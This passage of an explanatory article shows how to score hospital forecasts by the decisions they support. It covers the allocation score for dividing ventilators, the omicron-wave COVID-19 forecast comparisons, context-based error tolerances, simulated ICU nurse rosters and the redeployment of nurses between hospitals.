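1. State the loss $s(x, A)$ from taking action $x$ when the outcome is $A$.
2. Find the action $x^F$ that would have the lowest expected loss if the forecast were right.
3. Record the loss that this action brings once the outcome is clear, so that $S(F, A) = s(x^F, A)$.

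In the ten-week example, suppose each missing bed adds 3 to the loss and each spare bed adds 1. Each forecast is a single number, so the hospital prepares exactly that many beds. All three forecasts have the same MAE, but the average weekly loss is 55 for persistence, 81 for the forecast that is always 27 too low and 27 for the one that is always 27 too high.

Scores built this way are proper, because a forecaster who reports an honest belief leads the hospital to the action the forecaster expects to be best. If a hospital sets its own staffing under the newsvendor rule, the score is the pinball loss at the hospital's critical fractile, up to a constant multiplier. Gerding and colleagues point out that the designers of the WIS weighted its quantiles equally to approximate the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), not to match any public health decision.

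*Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026), which covers the combined hospital burden of influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, recommends linking forecasts to expected bed demand and staffing triggers so that analysts can judge whether hospitals could act on the forecasts.

### Dividing a fixed supply

Gerding and colleagues apply the recipe to a health authority that has $K$ units of a resource, such as ventilators, to divide among several places. The loss is the total unmet need. Moving one unit from one place to another helps if the second place is more likely to need it. The best allocation therefore makes the chance of a shortage the same everywhere, which means giving each place the same quantile of its forecast:

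$$x_i = q_{\tau,i}, \qquad \sum_i x_i = K$$

A hospital that sets its own staffing chooses $\tau$ from its costs. Here, the size of the supply determines $\tau$.

The allocation score is the unmet need that someone with perfect foresight would have avoided. If place $i$ turns out to need $A_i$, the score is:

$$S_K = \sum_i \max(A_i - x_i,\,0) - \max\Bigl(\sum_i A_i - K,\,0\Bigr)$$

The second term is the need that no allocation could have met. A score of zero is the best possible.

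Suppose the forecasts of need at two places are exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4. For exponential forecasts, the best allocation is proportional to the means, so the second place gets four times as much as the first. The actual needs turn out to be 1 and 10.

| Supply | Sent to first place | Sent to second place | Unmet need | Unavoidable | Allocation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
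| 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 5 units, the authority would leave 6 needs unmet even with a perfect forecast. With 20, it has enough for both places despite the poor forecast. The forecast's mistake matters only when supply is close to total need, because a unit sent to the wrong place could then have met a need elsewhere.

A forecast with means of 2 and 8 would lead to the same allocations and get the same scores as one with means of 1 and 4. It predicts twice as much need in both places, but the allocations here depend on the ratio between them. Both forecasts expect the second place to need four times as much as the first, but it actually needs ten times as much.

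### Forecasts of the omicron wave

Gerding and colleagues tested the score on the US COVID-19 hub's forecasts of daily hospital admissions, made two weeks ahead for the 50 states and Washington, DC. They imagined an authority with 15,000 units to distribute, where each new patient needed one. On 3 January 2022, hospitals admitted 19,581 patients, so about 4,600 would have gone without a unit even if the forecasts had been perfect.

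The table compares selected forecasts for that day and over 13 weeks of the omicron wave. Lower scores are better. The last row shows the score for dividing the supply in proportion to population, which requires no forecast.

| Method | Mean WIS, 3 January | Allocation score, 3 January | Mean WIS, 13 weeks | Allocation score, 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC-SI_kJalpha | **91** | 995 | 155 | 1,473 |
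| JHUAPL-Bucky | 102 | 1,358 | 112 | 643 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 129 | 1,540 | **67** | 526 |
| CU-select | 133 | **669** | 81 | 502 |
| Hub ensemble | 159 | 873 | 70 | **389** |
| Persistence baseline | 170 | 1,175 | 93 | 594 |
| By population | – | 865 | – | 464 |

For 3 January, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best mean WIS of the ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were closer to the actual numbers in many states, but following them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were too low and ranked fourth by WIS. They led to the best allocation because they captured the states' relative needs better, although Ohio would have received too much.

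Over the 13 weeks, the two rankings were broadly similar, with the same four models at the top in a different order. A general score was therefore a reasonable guide to which models would allocate well over the whole wave, but a poor one for the week near the peak.

The hub's ensemble beat allocation by population, with an average score 16% lower, but none of the individual models did. An authority that picked the model with the best WIS, JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, would have done worse than one that ignored forecasts and allocated by population.

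These averages depend heavily on a few weeks. Scores were highest in late December and late January, when admissions were close to 15,000, and low at the beginning and end of the wave. For 3 January, the researchers also tested supplies from 200 to 60,000 units, and the models' ranking changed little.

The teams had not prepared their forecasts for this test. They submitted 23 quantiles for each state, and Gerding and colleagues had to estimate the rest of each distribution. A hub could avoid this by telling teams about the score in advance and asking them to submit allocations.

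### When a shared bias does no harm

CU-select's result weakens the general argument against biased forecasts. Suppose two hospitals need 100 and 200 ventilators, an authority has 300 to allocate, and each forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10% of its mean. The table shows how different biases affect the allocation.

| Forecast | Sent to smaller hospital | Sent to larger hospital | Avoidable unmet need |
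|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Both 20% too low | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Both 20 ventilators too low | 92 | 208 | 8 |
| Only the larger hospital's 20% too low | 115 | 185 | 15 |

If the forecasts for two hospitals are too low by the same percentage, the bias largely cancels out when resources are divided between them. It cancels exactly only if the distributions have the same shape, so in practice the allocation might still change slightly. If both forecasts are too low by the same number, the smaller hospital loses out because the error is a larger share of its need. The harm is greatest when only one forecast is biased.

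The same bias is much more harmful if the larger hospital decides for itself how many ventilators to prepare. With a critical fractile of 0.75, it should prepare about 213, but a forecast that is 20% too low leads it to prepare only 171. A shared bias also matters if an authority can buy more ventilators, because the authority could conclude from a low national forecast that 300 is enough.

Errors from late forecasts are less likely to cancel out, because waves reach different places at different times. Suppose need at one hospital falls from 200 ventilators to 100 while need at another rises from 100 to 200. If the authority allocates 300 ventilators by the latest counts, the second hospital will be 100 short while the first has 100 too many. This may partly explain why the persistence baseline did worse than allocation by population during the omicron wave.

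### How large an error can a hospital absorb?

Instead of calculating the loss from a specific decision, Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, ask how large an error can be before a forecast becomes useless. They call this limit $\delta$. For a single-number forecast, the score is the absolute error divided by $\delta$, with a maximum of 1:

$$\mathrm{CRE} = \min\left(\frac{|F-A|}{\delta},\,1\right)$$

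Their weighted contextual interval score (WCIS) does the same for a forecast with intervals, averaging the score for the median $m$ with one for each of the $K$ intervals:

$$\mathrm{WCIS} = \frac{1}{K+1}\left(\min\left(\frac{|m-A|}{\delta},\,1\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\left(\frac{\alpha_k}{2\delta}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k},\,1\right)\right)$$

In the earlier example, the median was 140, the 80% interval ran from 110 to 170, and 190 patients came. If the hospital can absorb an error of 100 patients, the median scores 0.5 and the interval 0.26, so the WCIS is 0.38. If it can absorb only 40, the WCIS is 0.83.

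Marshall and colleagues tried the score on forecasts of COVID-19 bed occupancy at 42 Maryland hospitals from July 2021 to July 2022. They set $\delta$ to the hospital's typical daily change in COVID-19 beds multiplied by the number of days ahead. If a hospital can add or remove 4 beds a day, an error of 20 beds makes a two-day forecast useless, but a 14-day forecast with the same error scores 0.36 because managers have time to correct the mistake.

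By this measure, the 14-day forecasts generally did better than the two-day ones, even though they were less certain. Errors reached the limit much more often during the omicron wave. The score shows how often forecasts were useful, and analysts can use it to compare quiet periods with surges or small hospitals with large ones.

However, it doesn't distinguish a shortage from a surplus, and it isn't proper. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 45% chance of 100 admissions, a 10% chance of 150 and a 45% chance of 200, and $\delta$ is 50. Honestly reporting the median, 150, gives an expected score of 0.9. Forecasting 100 improves this to 0.55, although it ignores the possible surge. Marshall and colleagues recommend the score only for reviewing past forecasts, not for competitions between models.

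### Simulated intensive care rosters

Simulations that include notice periods and fixed shifts can show how a biased forecast affects staffing. In *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions*, Yang, Feelders and Siebes (2026) used records of real intensive care patients to simulate a 30-patient unit where nurses needed two hours' notice and worked eight-hour shifts.

The researchers first predicted each patient's probability $p_i$ of needing drugs to raise blood pressure within 24 hours. They then turned these probabilities into the number of nurses required:

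$$D = \left\lceil \sum_i p_i + 1.28\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)} \right\rceil$$

The first term is the expected number of patients who will need the drugs. The second is a safety margin that puts staffing at about the 0.9 quantile. The brackets mean rounding up. If each of 30 patients has a 20% risk, the expected number is 6 and the margin is 2.8, so the unit needs 9 nurses. The full method also smooths the risks over six hours and reduces them somewhat before adding the margin.

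The table gives average results from 30 simulated days. The last three columns show the total loss if an hour of shortage counts 3, 10 or 20 times as much as an hour of surplus.

| Policy | Shortage, nurse-hours | Surplus, nurse-hours | Loss at 3 to 1 | Loss at 10 to 1 | Loss at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected demand only | 22.9 | 26.4 | **95** | 255 | 484 |
| Expected demand plus margin | 14.8 | 72.4 | 117 | 220 | **368** |
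| Full method | 16.6 | 46.3 | 96 | **212** | 378 |
| React to current demand | 14.4 | 120.6 | 164 | 265 | 409 |

The best policy depends on how much a missing nurse costs relative to a spare one. The full method is best when that ratio is between about 3 and 14. At lower ratios the unit does better without a margin, and at higher ratios it does better with a larger one.

One artificial surge illustrates how acting early can help. Over 24 hours, the shortage was 24 nurse-hours under the full method, compared with 35 under the reactive policy. But on average over the 30 days, the reactive policy had slightly less shortage. It did this by leaving far more nurses idle, since those called in for one busy period stayed for eight hours.

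Yang, Feelders and Siebes found stronger evidence when they deliberately biased the predictions. Multiplying every predicted risk by 0.7 raised the average shortage from 16.6 to 30.3 nurse-hours. Multiplying by 1.3 reduced it only to 14.5 and raised staffing costs by 23%. Adding random noise to the predictions barely changed the shortage, although more noise might have. When the unit adds up its patients' risks, individual errors can cancel out unless they are all in the same direction.

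More accurate predictions didn't necessarily lead to less shortage either. Of three prediction models, a transformer best separated high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but a simpler logistic regression led to a shortage of 15.0 nurse-hours, compared with 16.2 for the transformer, at nearly the same cost. These differences are small compared with the variation between days, so they don't show that the simpler model is better for staffing.

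### Moving nurses between hospitals

*Dynamic Redeployment of Nurses Across Hospitals* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the harm from late forecasts in a simulation of four hospitals that share nurses. Planners arrange transfers at the start of each week and adjust them every day. They pay a small fee to cancel a planned transfer and a premium to arrange one without notice.

The simulated planners estimated demand from the previous three weeks, so their forecasts were too low while demand was rising. As a result, a plan that minimised the average cost under those forecasts sent too few nurses to the busiest hospitals. Liu and colleagues compared this plan with a robust plan, which also prepares for demand somewhat different from the forecasts. Each week, they chose how much extra variation to allow for based on what had worked best the week before.

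The robust plan cost 2% to 6% less during the first ten weeks, when demand was rising. Afterwards, the two plans cost about the same, and the robust one usually added no extra protection. Over all 27 weeks, the robust plan cost only 1.4% less, so the average hides most of the benefit during growth. The savings were larger with six weeks of past data, which made the forecasts lag further, and with a steeper simulated rise.

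Other changes saved these hospitals much more than adjusting how planners handled forecast errors. Letting nurses move directly between any two hospitals, instead of only to and from the central one, reduced costs by about 31%.

### Evidence from working hospitals

Nurses may not accept the transfers that a model recommends. Liu and colleagues based their simulation on Indiana University Health, a network of 16 hospitals. The network first decided on transfers early each morning, but few nurses took part because they wanted more notice. Planners now make tentative assignments two weeks ahead and revise them on the day. The longer notice makes the programme more practical but requires forecasts further ahead.

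Field studies often measure how a tool affects planning instead of how it affects patients. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that forecast workload and produced rotas for 156 nurses, substantially reducing scheduling time and errors. These benefits don't show whether wards had fewer shortages or patients waited less.

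A fair trial could randomly assign days or wards to two forecasting methods and compare shortages and waits. If shortages varied as much as in the intensive care simulation, the trial would need about 50 days with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between staffing to expected demand and using the full method. Comparing the methods in a surge would take much longer.

### Disputed costs and different users

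Decision-based scores depend on costs that people may disagree about. Liu and colleagues set the cost of a nurse shortage at 15 times the daily bonus for working away from home, so that planners would always prefer an emergency transfer to a shortage. In the intensive care simulation, the best policy depends on the costs chosen. An analyst can show this by reporting results for a range of plausible costs, but can't settle how much a hospital should pay to avoid harming a patient.

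The allocation score also treats every unmet need as equally bad. If two allocations each leave 100 patients without ventilators, they get the same score, even if all 100 patients in one case live in a single poor district. Gerding and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores fairness. The score also assumes that the allocation doesn't affect later demand, so it suits ventilators better than vaccines.

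A score designed for one decision may be useless for another. The forecast that best divides ventilators among states may be too low for a hospital planning its own beds, as CU-select's was. For officials who use forecasts to inform the public, it may be impossible to define a loss function. A hub that publishes one forecast for all these users has a good reason to rank models by a general score.

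Palmer and Richardson show that a general score, the CRPS, measures a forecast's average value to an imagined group of users when it is compared with the CRPS of a simple reference forecast. The users' cost-loss ratios, $C/L$, are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the users care about each level of the outcome in proportion to how often it occurs. Few of them resemble a hospital preparing for a surge. If the hospital's precaution costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, its ratio is 0.1, and only a tenth of the users have a ratio that low. The score also gives little weight to levels of demand that occur only in a surge.

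Makkuni and Joshi warn that forecasts that overreact can lead to repeated, unnecessary changes to plans, even if their average accuracy is acceptable. A hospital can account for this by adding a penalty to the loss each time a forecast leads it to open or close a ward.

This scoring method assumes that planners do exactly what a forecast implies, but they often don't. Rollwagen and colleagues tested a prototype scheduling tool with 16 nurses and ward managers. Participants accepted about 4.4 of the tool's 6 suggested changes on average, and adding explanations made almost no difference. Many misread the prediction intervals when asked which days were most or least uncertain. Showing the intervals lowered participants' average confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

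A forecast may estimate the 0.75 quantile very well and still have little value if managers misunderstand it or staff to the median anyway. A biased forecast may do less harm than one would expect from its score if experienced managers already add a few nurses to it. Gerding and colleagues suggest comparing decisions made with a forecast against those that experts would make without it. A hospital could ask managers to write down a staffing level before and after they see the forecast, then compare the losses from the two levels.
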